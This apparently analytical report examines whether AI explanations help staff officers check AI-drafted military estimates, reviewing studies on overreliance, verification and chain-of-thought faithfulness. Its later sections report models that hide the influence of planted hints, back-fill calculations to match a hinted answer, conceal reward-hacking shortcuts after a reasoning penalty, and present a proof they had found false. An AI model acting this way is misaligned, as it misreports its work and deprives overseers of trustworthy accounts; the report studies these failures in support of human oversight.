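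A reviewer can accept a wrong answer because the reason given for it is plausible, or reject a right answer because the reason is bad. Suppose a draft says that a column can reach the linkup in two hours by a road whose bridge is down. An officer who checks the route learns that it fails, but another road might still get the column there in time. The check has prevented an error but hasn't produced an answer, so the officer still has to work one out by hand.

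A small change to the maze makes verification much harder. Suppose the maze has three exits, and the AI must find the one with the shortest route from the start. It names an exit and draws the route. Anyone can confirm that the route is legal and count its steps, but they can't tell from it whether another exit has a shorter route. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not lead to complementary performance, but that showing the shortest routes to all three exits would. They tested neither prediction. The second may be too optimistic, because a reader can compare the three routes shown but still has to trust that the AI didn't overlook a shorter one.

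This difference matters for staff work because a commander usually wants to know which option is best. A single worked route proves that the trucks can get through. A claim that it is the fastest or safest route requires a comparison with alternatives, and a draft that omits them gives the officer nothing to check the claim against.

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90% of the route through a maze might save enough effort to help. But the reader has to know enough to use the explanation. For this point, Fok and Weld draw on research by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues into how groups solve problems. When a solution was easy to demonstrate, a group needed only one member to find it, provided that member had the time and motivation to show the others and they knew enough to recognize that it was right. By the same reasoning,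 an intelligence officer may be unable to verify a fuel calculation that a supply officer can check at a glance.

### Two meanings of appropriate reliance

Researchers often say explanations should produce "appropriate reliance," but they use the phrase in two ways. Under what Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, people rely appropriately if they accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. The maze studies used this standard, as does the usual measure of overreliance. Under strategy-graded reliance, people rely appropriately if they follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would.

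The two standards can give opposite results. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer is clearly sensible, but if that answer is wrong, the decision counts as overreliance under the outcome-graded standard. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard, which judges a decision by what the person could have known when making it. By that standard, an officer who accepts a wrong march time may have followed a good policy and been unlucky.

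Outcome-graded measures can also make a review look better than it was. In the meals experiment, people who had to think first were less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but in about a quarter of those cases they chose a different wrong ingredient. Similarly, an officer who replaces a wrong fuel figure with another wrong one has avoided overreliance, but the trucks may still run out of fuel.

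The strategy-graded standard is hard to apply because officers rarely know how often they or the tool are wrong, and it leaves out effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), like the delegation model by Huang and colleagues, shows that effort can make it rational for people to accept an AI's answer even when they are more likely to be right on their own. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions to offset this effect.

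In the computer simulations in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), overreliance on hard tasks was highest with a poor AI, but regret, the paper's measure of the harm from mistakes in reliance, was highest with a good one. The simulated users had so little ability on hard tasks that following a poor AI often lost them little. Although the users were simulated, the results are a reason for a staff to track the harm that errors do as well as the number of wrong lines that officers accept.

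### Later evidence and limits

No independent team appears to have repeated the maze experiments. Some later results look less encouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) measured how well people distinguished right AI suggestions from wrong ones before and after they received various kinds of support. Neither written nor visual explanations produced a significant improvement.

Such a result might count against Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory, or the theory might explain it, because the explanations may not have made checking easy enough. The team suggests that explanations failed in earlier studies with reviews because the task may have been too easy, and in those with logic questions because the explanations may have been too complicated. Both suggestions are reasonable, but almost any disappointing result would fit one or the other, which is a weakness of the theory. In a stricter test,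 researchers would measure how long people take to do a task and to check an explanation, and use those times to predict the result before the experiment began. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post on a paper with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, makes a related case for specifying the purpose of an explanation in advance and calculating how much it could improve decisions.

The theory also requires explanations that developers mostly can't yet supply. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos noted that few existing techniques make checking substantially less work than doing the task by hand, and added, "Maybe we need to build some."

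Applying the maze results to a headquarters requires several further assumptions. The participants were online workers in the United States who earned $4 for about 20 minutes, and in the bonus study a wrong answer cost them at most 50 cents. Higher stakes might make officers check more carefully, as the larger bonus did for participants, but fear of a serious mistake may not affect people the way the hope of a small reward does. Each maze had one right answer, unlike many questions in an estimate. The AI was wrong one time in five, and people who see errors less often have less reason to look for them. In pilot tests, even small changes to the screen, such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name, altered the results.

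Professionals may also want evidence that a tool works rather than an explanation of each output. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to examine the reasons behind predictions for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. A staff could ask for similar evidence, but someone would first have to audit enough of the tool's drafts to provide it.

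## What people do with explanations written by language models

People can check a highlighted route through a maze by looking at whether it crosses a wall, but a language model's wrong written rationale can look as sound as a right one. Researchers have recently tested how people respond to such rationales when checking facts, judging exam answers and solving logic questions. The rationales often led people to accept more of the AI's answers. Whether people also accepted more wrong answers seems to have depended partly on what else they could read.

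### Explanations in place of the document

At Fort Polk, a tool pulled tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order, and somebody then had to check the list. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a civilian version of this job. They gave 162 Americans, recruited online, tables of facts about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found, and said that an AI had extracted them from three articles. About 30% of the entries were wrong. To check an entry, a third of the participants could read the whole article, another third could read only the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked closest to the entry, and the rest could read only a language model's explanation of it.

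| What participants could read | Average time per correct judgment | Entries accepted | Wrong entries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 19% |
| Language model's explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column is estimated from the paper's average acceptance and accuracy, and assumes that exactly 30% of the entries were wrong. People with explanations took just over half as long as people with the article and, by this estimate, accepted more than twice as many of the wrong entries.

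The harm from explanations barely shows in overall accuracy, which was 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with explanations. These differences could be due to chance. Most entries were right, and people with explanations accepted nearly all of those, which offset many of the errors they missed. They were also as confident as everyone else. A staff that judged a tool by how often its reviewers reached the right verdict would probably overlook the missed errors.

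The explanations shortened the time people took to decide, but did not necessarily lower the verification cost. Someone with an explanation but no article may have no way to check the entry, and may decide quickly for that reason. The retrieved paragraphs did make checking easier. People who had them were over a quarter faster than people with the article and seem to have caught at least as many errors, though they also rejected more of the correct entries, about 16% against 9%.

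The researchers' instructions may have made the explanations more persuasive than they would be on a military staff. They told participants that a different AI would check each entry and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify the entry. For some of the wrong entries, the model instead explained why the entry was wrong. Officers who know that an explanation comes from the tool that wrote the draft may be more suspicious.

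All three groups were about equally accurate on short factual entries, such as a study's location, but people with the article were more accurate on lists and summaries than people with explanations. The researchers describe this comparison as exploratory, but it suggests that a staff should expect more trouble with a model's summary of the division's plan than with a single deadline taken from it.

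### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in how much people relied on an AI's verdicts with or without explanations. The experiment showed 208 people verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half the verdicts were wrong, and each was based on two documents that participants could always open with a click. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or say that they needed to do more research. They used 36% of the wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 39% when a language model explained the verdict, and 32% when it explained why the AI was more or less certain.

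The explanations reduced the share of participants who opened all the evidence from 83% to between 55% and 57%. Since the explanations quoted the documents, some readers may have needed to open only one of the two, or neither. These participants faced no penalty for asking for more research, whereas an officer who sends a question back to the intelligence section loses time and may be more tempted to use a doubtful answer.

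In early trial sessions, people concentrated so heavily on the documents that they ignored the AI. The team therefore asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict, instead of whether each claim was true, and limited them to five minutes per claim. People seem willing to read evidence when it is short and easy to access, but they aren't always good judges of it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was respectable. A fuel requirement stated to the nearest gallon could have the same effect on an officer.

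Links to sources can help even when few people follow them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers to general-knowledge questions, including the wrong ones. Clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues report that participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suspect that much of the benefit came from the sources' credibility. The researchers had made sure that the sources contained correct information. Staff officers would not have that protection if a drafting tool attached a real-looking citation to an invented phase line.

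Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. If a draft has a column leaving at 0200, driving for three hours and arriving at 0400, an officer can see that something is wrong without consulting another document. This kind of check catches only errors that produce a contradiction, and only if the reader notices it.

### When readers cannot check the answer

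Sometimes a reader has neither the documents nor the expertise to test an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) set out to create this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high school graduates and showed each of them an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw something different alongside the answers. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text the model generates before it answers.

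| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of the answers a person judged right that were actually wrong. Someone who accepted everything would score 50%.

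The paper's abstract calls traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative," and its introduction says that they increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in its results, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. A footnote attributes this to the participants' limited knowledge, but every group had limited knowledge. One-sided arguments persuaded people to accept about four more wrong answers in every hundred, but also nearly fourteen more right ones.

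The group that saw arguments for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. This is encouraging, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the advantage over the group with no explanation amounts to roughly seven decisions. The ranking could easily change in a larger experiment.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They accepted 87% of answers when they rated the reasoning trace as helpful and 36% when they rated it as unhelpful, but their verdicts were correct less often in the first case (56%) than in the second (67%). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) from its utility (whether it helps them reach a goal, such as a better decision). A survey asking officers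 whether they like a tool's rationales would measure plausibility rather than utility.

### A measure of error verifiability

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, so a reviewer's accuracy says little about the explanations. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that avoids this. A reader first judges each answer without its justification, which sorts the answers into four groups:

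- wrong answers that the reader accepted
- wrong answers that the reader rejected
- right answers that the reader rejected
- right answers that the reader accepted

A reader then judges each answer with its justification. The score is the plain average of the shares judged correctly in the four groups. A reader who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, which averages to 0.5, no better than guessing. Justifications that always led to the right verdict would score 1.

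The team tested this on 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test in mathematics. The students judged answers to competition-style problems correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% of the time with one. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the gap is about four judgments out of 152 and could be chance. When AI models acted as readers and had to reply at once, without working through the problem, justifications raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. Justifications may therefore most help readers who could not have judged the answer unaided. Similarly, in Palod's experiment, people who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged answers best when they saw no explanation, though this result is probably based on only a few dozen judgments.

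Zhu and colleagues used only AI readers for their larger comparisons, after finding that these agreed moderately with the students. More accurate models tended to write less verifiable justifications, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. One small model's justifications also became less verifiable after its developers trained it to favor the better-rated of two answers. Before this training, its justifications for school arithmetic exposed 72% of the errors that readers had missed without them. Afterwards, they exposed 60%. These results fit the Fort Polk captains' worry about polished errors, although the models tested are now well behind the best available.

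Rewriting the justifications in simpler, more formal or more structured language brought no consistent gain and gave readers nothing new to test. Adding outside information did help. For mathematics, the researchers had a model compare the answer with other attempts at the same problem and point out disagreements, which showed readers where to look. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones.

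### Law-school questions, where explanations helped

The strongest evidence for model-written explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 students with technical backgrounds ten hard logic questions from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT's answers were right on six and wrong on four. Students earned money for each correct answer.

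| Shown to students | Accuracy | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

To correct an error, a student had to reject the AI's answer and choose the right one. ChatGPT's explanations helped students both to follow good answers and to correct bad ones, which is rare in this research. Students who had these explanations were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, though they still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Every group worked with the AI, so the experiment did not test whether these students did better than they would have alone.

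The gain in accuracy is large and statistically clear, but the gain in error correction is less certain because it comes from only four questions. With 20 students in each group, 47.5% is 38 corrections out of 80, and 27.5% is 22. An obvious flaw in ChatGPT's explanation for one question could account for much of that difference. The paper also prints the same test statistic for error correction as for accuracy, probably a copying mistake, so it is unclear how firm the correction result is. The students had to know English, but the researchers did not test how well, so the explanations may have helped some of them simply by clarifying the question.

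The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a grid. In one experiment, 100 students worked in five groups. Those without AI solved 25% of the puzzles and those with it solved between 54% and 61%, but no form of explanation helped significantly more than the AI's answer alone. In another, 27 students answered each puzzle, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation, though their confidence rose at that last step.

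### How well verification cost fits

The maze experiments would predict much of this. The text of a law-school question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare an explanation with the sentence it refers to. The visual puzzles also contain everything needed to solve them, but the reader has to translate words into shapes, much as maze participants had to trace written directions across a grid. The exam problems required knowledge that most participants lacked. In the endangered-animals experiment, people who received explanations had no article to compare them with.

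The results on the logic questions still don't fit the theory well. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought the explanations of these questions in Bansal's experiment might have been too complicated to help people. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that experiment, and students corrected somewhat more errors with them than with the AI's answer alone, though the difference may be due to chance. ChatGPT's explanations may have been easier to check, since students rated them clearer than the expert's (4.4 out of 5 against 3.7). But nobody measured how long the checking took, and people can find an explanation clear without being able to tell whether it is right.

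The exam problems raise a different difficulty. Reasoning traces increased the acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and left the acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. If people had no means of checking, they should have accepted more of both. Perhaps they could test a single step of a solution they could never have produced, which would be a partial check that takes little effort and is compatible with the theory. Or perhaps the traces behind wrong answers were worded less confidently. That would mean people can sometimes tell right from wrong by how an explanation reads, which the Fort Polk captains could not do with their drafts.

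Verification cost also doesn't explain why people in Kim's experiment benefited from sources they seldom opened. They may have taken the presence of a source as a sign of quality, and that sign happened to be reliable because the researchers had chosen good sources.

The theory still helps a staff see where explanations are most dangerous. A draft might include the claim that the brigade has enough fuel "because the morning report shows the tankers at 80%." An officer who can open the report is in roughly the same position as Warren's participants, and may or may not open it. An officer with only a printed draft is closer to the people who accepted most of the wrong entries about endangered animals.

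### From students and online workers to officers

None of these experiments used officers, who usually know the subject better than online participants and must answer to a commander. Both differences could make officers harder to mislead.

The closest military comparison is Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which tested advice without explanations. In 2025, 236 West Point cadets used three features, such as tail shape, to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with ten seconds or less for each aircraft. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

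In the easier trials with AI advice, where the picture showed enough to test the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when testing was still under way, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

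Cadets were no better than the public at using good advice. The researchers count 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of correct advice. These figures may be too high, because people counted as following the advice only if they changed their answer, and some may have been right to begin with.

Military training may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They surveyed the cadets and the public three years apart, one group before chatbots became common and the other after, and the cadets knew more about AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice trials, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice trials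 measure skill only roughly. The advice also came without reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether cadets would be as hard to mislead if a well-written paragraph supported the wrong answer.

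## Rationales that do not show how the model reached its answer

A well-written rationale can also mislead an officer about where an answer came from. A language model might copy a fuel figure from an old order and then write out a calculation that arrives at the same figure. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it accurately reports what led the model to its answer, so this calculation would be unfaithful.

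Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful rationale. Each stated step has to matter, so that reversing it could change the answer. The answer has to depend on the stated steps and not on some other cause. The rationale has to include every important cause, though not every internal computation. The reasoning also has to be sound. This last condition fits awkwardly with the others, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge.

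Lindsey and colleagues examined the inner workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that its explanation of a simple sum did not match how it had computed the answer. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

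### Testing with planted hints

Few people can examine a model's inner workings, so most researchers test faithfulness from its inputs and outputs. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful rationale should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. In one experiment, they arranged the examples in the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the rationales never mentioned the pattern and argued in detail for the wrong answers.

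In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to produce long reasoning traces. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When a hint changed the model's answer, the trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it discloses what influenced the answer.

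Later that year, Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4 described a similar test. The model followed hints much less often than its predecessors, and in some settings hardly ever. When it did follow them, it mentioned them about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. A better model may therefore be harder to bias but no more likely to mention what biased it.

Young ran the largest of these tests, on 12 models that anyone can download. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. They changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and an AI judge decided whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence.

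| Hint | Answers changed | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

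The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. On about one in ten hinted questions, the model gave the hinted wrong answer and did not acknowledge the hint in its trace.

The figure for earlier answers is the most worrying for a staff, because a drafting tool may well be working from last week's order or its own previous draft. It may also be the least reliable, because those hints changed only about 11% of answers, and some of the changes may have been random, with no influence to acknowledge. But Young also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones, which an old order seems to resemble more closely, less than 2% of the time.

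These rates depend heavily on how researchers phrase the hints and what they count. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. When Young instead counted any telltale keyword, such as a reference to the professor, as an acknowledgment, the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Many traces evidently mentioned the professor without making clear that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Likewise, a draft could cite last month's order "for reference" without making clear that its fuel figure came straight from that order.

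An officer may see only the final answer, not the trace. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, referred to the hint in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress the information, but the answers may have omitted the hint because they were short replies to multiple-choice questions and nobody had asked the models to list their influences.

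None of these tests used military estimates, and Young did not test the commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok that the Pentagon offers. The rates are best read as evidence that undisclosed influence is common, not as a forecast for any particular tool.

### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete rationales as unfaithful, though any short account of a large computation must leave things out. In some models, more than half of the rationales that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When they gave models a larger budget for answering, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through the written reasoning even when that reasoning didn't mention it.

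*Thought Branches* (2025) describes how that might happen. Its researchers took traces that were written with a hint present but didn't mention it, and added them, one sentence at a time, to the same question without the hint. The model became more likely to give the hinted answer, usually little by little rather than at any one sentence. With a hint present, models also wrote "Wait," a word that often precedes a correction, 30% less frequently. The hint had influenced many small decisions about which facts to recall and when to go back, so such a trace has no single bad line for a reviewer to find.

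Other rationales do seem to come after the decision. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning, and could change the answer by altering that activity. When they pushed the model toward a wrong answer, its reasoning sometimes included made-up facts that supported the answer, and sometimes did not lead to the answer at all.

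Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint doesn't make the rest of a rationale false. But an important omission can mislead a reviewer as much as a false statement. An officer who reads that a fuel figure is based on the truck count and the length of the march will check those two things and won't think to look at the old order.

### Google's training run

Training can make models less open about what they do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

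According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking vocabulary became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while features of hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the 26% increase applies to the same shortcuts, the number it took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled.

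In a comparable run, Google kept the reasoning out of view, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. The experiment was small and not part of any model that Google released, so it doesn't show how often the Gemini on a government computer leaves things out. It is more useful as a warning about training methods. If a unit that builds its own bots, as the Fort Polk brigade did, trained one on officers' ratings of how sound its reasons looked, the bot might give better-looking reasons while still reaching its answers the same way.

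### A back-filled fuel figure

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey's team gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended at 4, but the team's analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backward, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports a more blatant example from GPT-5.1. The problem was to add up the stories that three children had written, and the model correctly reached 360. The hint was 396, which is 10% more, so the model invented a 10% bonus for the children and answered 396. Its trace mentioned the hint, but someone who saw only a polished final calculation could have thought the bonus was part of the problem.

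The same thing could happen in a supply estimate. The brigade in the earlier example needs 12,000 gallons to move 100 trucks for 12 hours at the published rate of 10 gallons an hour per truck. The files supplied to the drafting tool include last month's order for a move by 75 trucks, which called for 9,000 gallons. The model copies the 9,000-gallon figure and writes that 100 trucks will need 9,000 gallons because they will each use 7.5 gallons an hour on good roads for 12 hours.

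An officer who only reads this learns that the model's calculation is complete and uses the right kinds of quantities. Someone who knows the rate by heart will question the 7.5, but anyone else may assume that the model looked it up.

An officer who recomputes the line multiplies 100 by 12 by 7.5 and gets 9,000. This confirms that the total follows from the inputs, but not that the inputs are right. A calculation built backward from its answer will normally pass this check, because the model chose the inputs to fit. The check may even do harm if it makes the officer more confident.

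An officer can find the error by tracing each input to its source. The maintenance report confirms the 100 trucks and the movement plan confirms the 12 hours, but the published table gives 10 gallons an hour per truck. The draft is therefore 3,000 gallons short, and at the published rate the trucks would run out of fuel after nine hours. Software can automate some of this tracing.

Even then, the officer hasn't learned that the figure came from the old order. The officer can correct the fuel line without knowing this, but it could matter a good deal for the rest of the estimate, because a model that copied the fuel figure may have copied the water and ammunition figures too. To find out where the fuel figure came from, the staff could use the researchers' method of removing the old order from the files and asking for the estimate several more times. If the fuel figure changes to 12,000, the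 old order was probably the source.

Now suppose that last month's move also involved 100 trucks for 12 hours, so the old order called for 12,000 gallons. The model copies that figure and writes that 100 trucks at 10 gallons an hour for 12 hours will need 12,000 gallons. This rationale is just as unfaithful, but the officer can safely use it because every input has a good source and the total is right.

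### Whether faithfulness matters if a claim can be checked

That second calculation illustrates Fok and Weld's argument that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people also reach answers quickly and work out the justification later. The justification may misdescribe how the person found the answer but still let someone else confirm it. By contrast, a full list of the numerical weights in a large statistical model would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could verify a prediction by reading it.

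An episode from the training of Claude Opus 4 partly supports them. Anthropic had accidentally asked the model to prove a false theorem in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs mechanically. In its trace, the model found a counterexample and concluded that the theorem was false. It then presented a plausible-looking proof without mentioning this. If a user had run the proof through Lean, the software would have rejected it within seconds, but a user who could only read it might have believed the theorem.

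The reply to Fok and Weld is that people who can't verify a claim treat the rationale as evidence of how the model reached it, and an unfaithful rationale gives them false evidence. Barez and colleagues call the core problem "misplaced trust" and argue that sensitive uses require an audit of the reasoning as well as the answer.

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 60% chance that the enemy's reserve will move north, and says so in planning notes that the drafting tool can read. The tool's draft also concludes that the reserve will move north, and cites three reports of vehicles on the northern road. If the model assessed the enemy independently, and such assessments predict a northern move in 80% of cases where one occurs and 20% of cases where none does, its agreement should raise the commander's estimate to about 86%. If the model followed the notes, its agreement adds no evidence and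 the estimate should stay at 60%. The rationale could read the same in both cases. The staff can still weigh the vehicle reports, but they would be wrong to count the draft's conclusion as a second opinion. In Young's test, the professor hint, which is the closest to a commander's stated view, went unacknowledged in nearly half the cases where it changed the answer.

Fok and Weld could answer that a faithful explanation wouldn't show whether the estimate is right either. It may accurately report weak evidence, and the reserve may move south whatever the model considered. That is true, but the staff would at least know that they had one opinion instead of two. Fok and Weld's paper also leaves room for this use of explanations. They write that doctors should be concerned if an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. That warning is useful only if the mark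 really influenced the diagnosis.

The two positions therefore apply to different statements, often within the same estimate. Fok and Weld's position covers fuel and water totals with traceable inputs, march times that come with a route and a speed, load limits for bridges with a recorded rating, and tasks or deadlines taken from the division's order. An officer with the documents can check these however the model produced them. The reply applies to statements about what the enemy intends, how much ammunition a battle will use, and whether tankers can refill without drawing fire. It also applies to statements about ground that nobody has visited, until scouts can reach it.

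The reply also applies to claims about how thoroughly a model has searched, even when they look factual. If a bot like the one at Fort Polk wrote that nothing in 25,000 spot reports suggested a second enemy column, and cited four of them, an officer could open those four in a few minutes. But the officer would have to trust the bot's rationale on whether it had given the other reports any weight.

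## Checking logistics estimates

Most of a supply estimate is multiplication, which an officer can check quickly. The inputs are harder to check. They range from the number of trucks, which the officer can confirm from a report, to a guess about how many hours the trucks will run, which nobody can verify in advance.

### How a supply estimate is made

Planners count the people or equipment, then multiply by a length of time and a planning factor, which is a published rate such as pounds of ice per soldier per day. They add a margin and compare the result with the stocks and transport they have.

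*Logistics forecasting and estimates in the brigade combat team* (Johnson and Coryell, 2016) gives the example of 100 soldiers who eat three packaged meals a day and receive two days' food at a time. They need 600 meals, or 50 cases. Johnson and Coryell, who trained brigades at the Army's National Training Center in California, advise adding 10% in case another unit turns up, which makes 55 cases. If the soldiers' unit already has 20, the supply section has to deliver 35.

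Delivery needs its own estimate. Johnson and Coryell add 40 to 70 minutes to the driving time for loading and unloading meals. A draft that left out this time would be wrong by about as much as the march times that the section chiefs corrected at Fort Polk. Johnson and Coryell also advise resting a third of the vehicles and crews when the mission allows, so a draft that counts every truck may overstate the available transport by half.

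### Where the planning factors come from

The Planning Data Branch of the Army's Combined Arms Support Command develops the factors, and the Army's logistics staff approves them each year. *Operational Logistics Planner for a Leaner, More Capable Expeditionary Army* (Reith, Van Drew and Hines, 2016) describes how the branch distributes the factors through a program called OPLOG Planner. A planner selects units and equipment and answers questions about the mission, and the program estimates the supplies needed. The branch draws on supply transaction records and on profiles of how long each kind of vehicle idles, how far it travels and on what surfaces. Its analysts also look for absurd values, such as a 50-pound pair of boots.

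The Logistics Estimation Workbook is less formal. A former Army instructor built this Excel spreadsheet in 1998, and its users have kept it up to date. Green (2016) reports in *The Logistics Estimation Workbook* that one brigade's planners supplied the basis for a worksheet on tents and latrines, and that a deployment to Iraq led to additions for concrete and waste water. A newer web tool, Mercury, lets a planner enter a unit's actual mix of people, vehicles and weapons and get an estimate in minutes. Mercury does not use AI, but McLachlan (2026) argues in *Data-Centric Command and Control* that the Army should add it.

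These tools give officers a good but imperfect reference for checking a draft. When the Planning Data Branch has no data on a new item, it substitutes data from a similar one. As of 2016, it updated the usage profiles only every two years. Another Army spreadsheet, the Quick Logistics Estimation Tool, assumes that a unit has all its authorized equipment and that all of it works. Brigades with new vehicles or large numbers of drones therefore have the most reason to doubt the published figures.

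### Eight hours or fourteen

Johnson and Coryell's fuel example is a company with 14 Bradleys, armored vehicles that carry infantry. At their published rates, a Bradley burns 18 gallons an hour on rugged terrain and 1.4 gallons an hour while idling. They assume that each vehicle moves for 8 hours of the day and idles for the other 16:

- moving: 14 × 18 × 8 = 2,016 gallons
- idling: 14 × 1.4 × 16 = about 314 gallons
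- total: about 2,330 gallons

An officer with a calculator can confirm this in a minute. If the company instead has to move for 14 hours and idles for 10, the fuel for moving rises by 75%, to 3,528 gallons, and the total rises by about 60%, to 3,724. Both calculations are correct, but repeating them will not show whether the company will move for 8 hours or 14.

The usual 10% margin would not cover the difference. It adds 233 gallons to the original total, and each additional hour of movement takes 232, so it covers only one of the six extra hours the company in this example needs.

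As with march times, a rationale would help only if it stated the assumption behind the figure. An officer who sees that the estimate assumes 8 hours can ask the operations section whether that is realistic.

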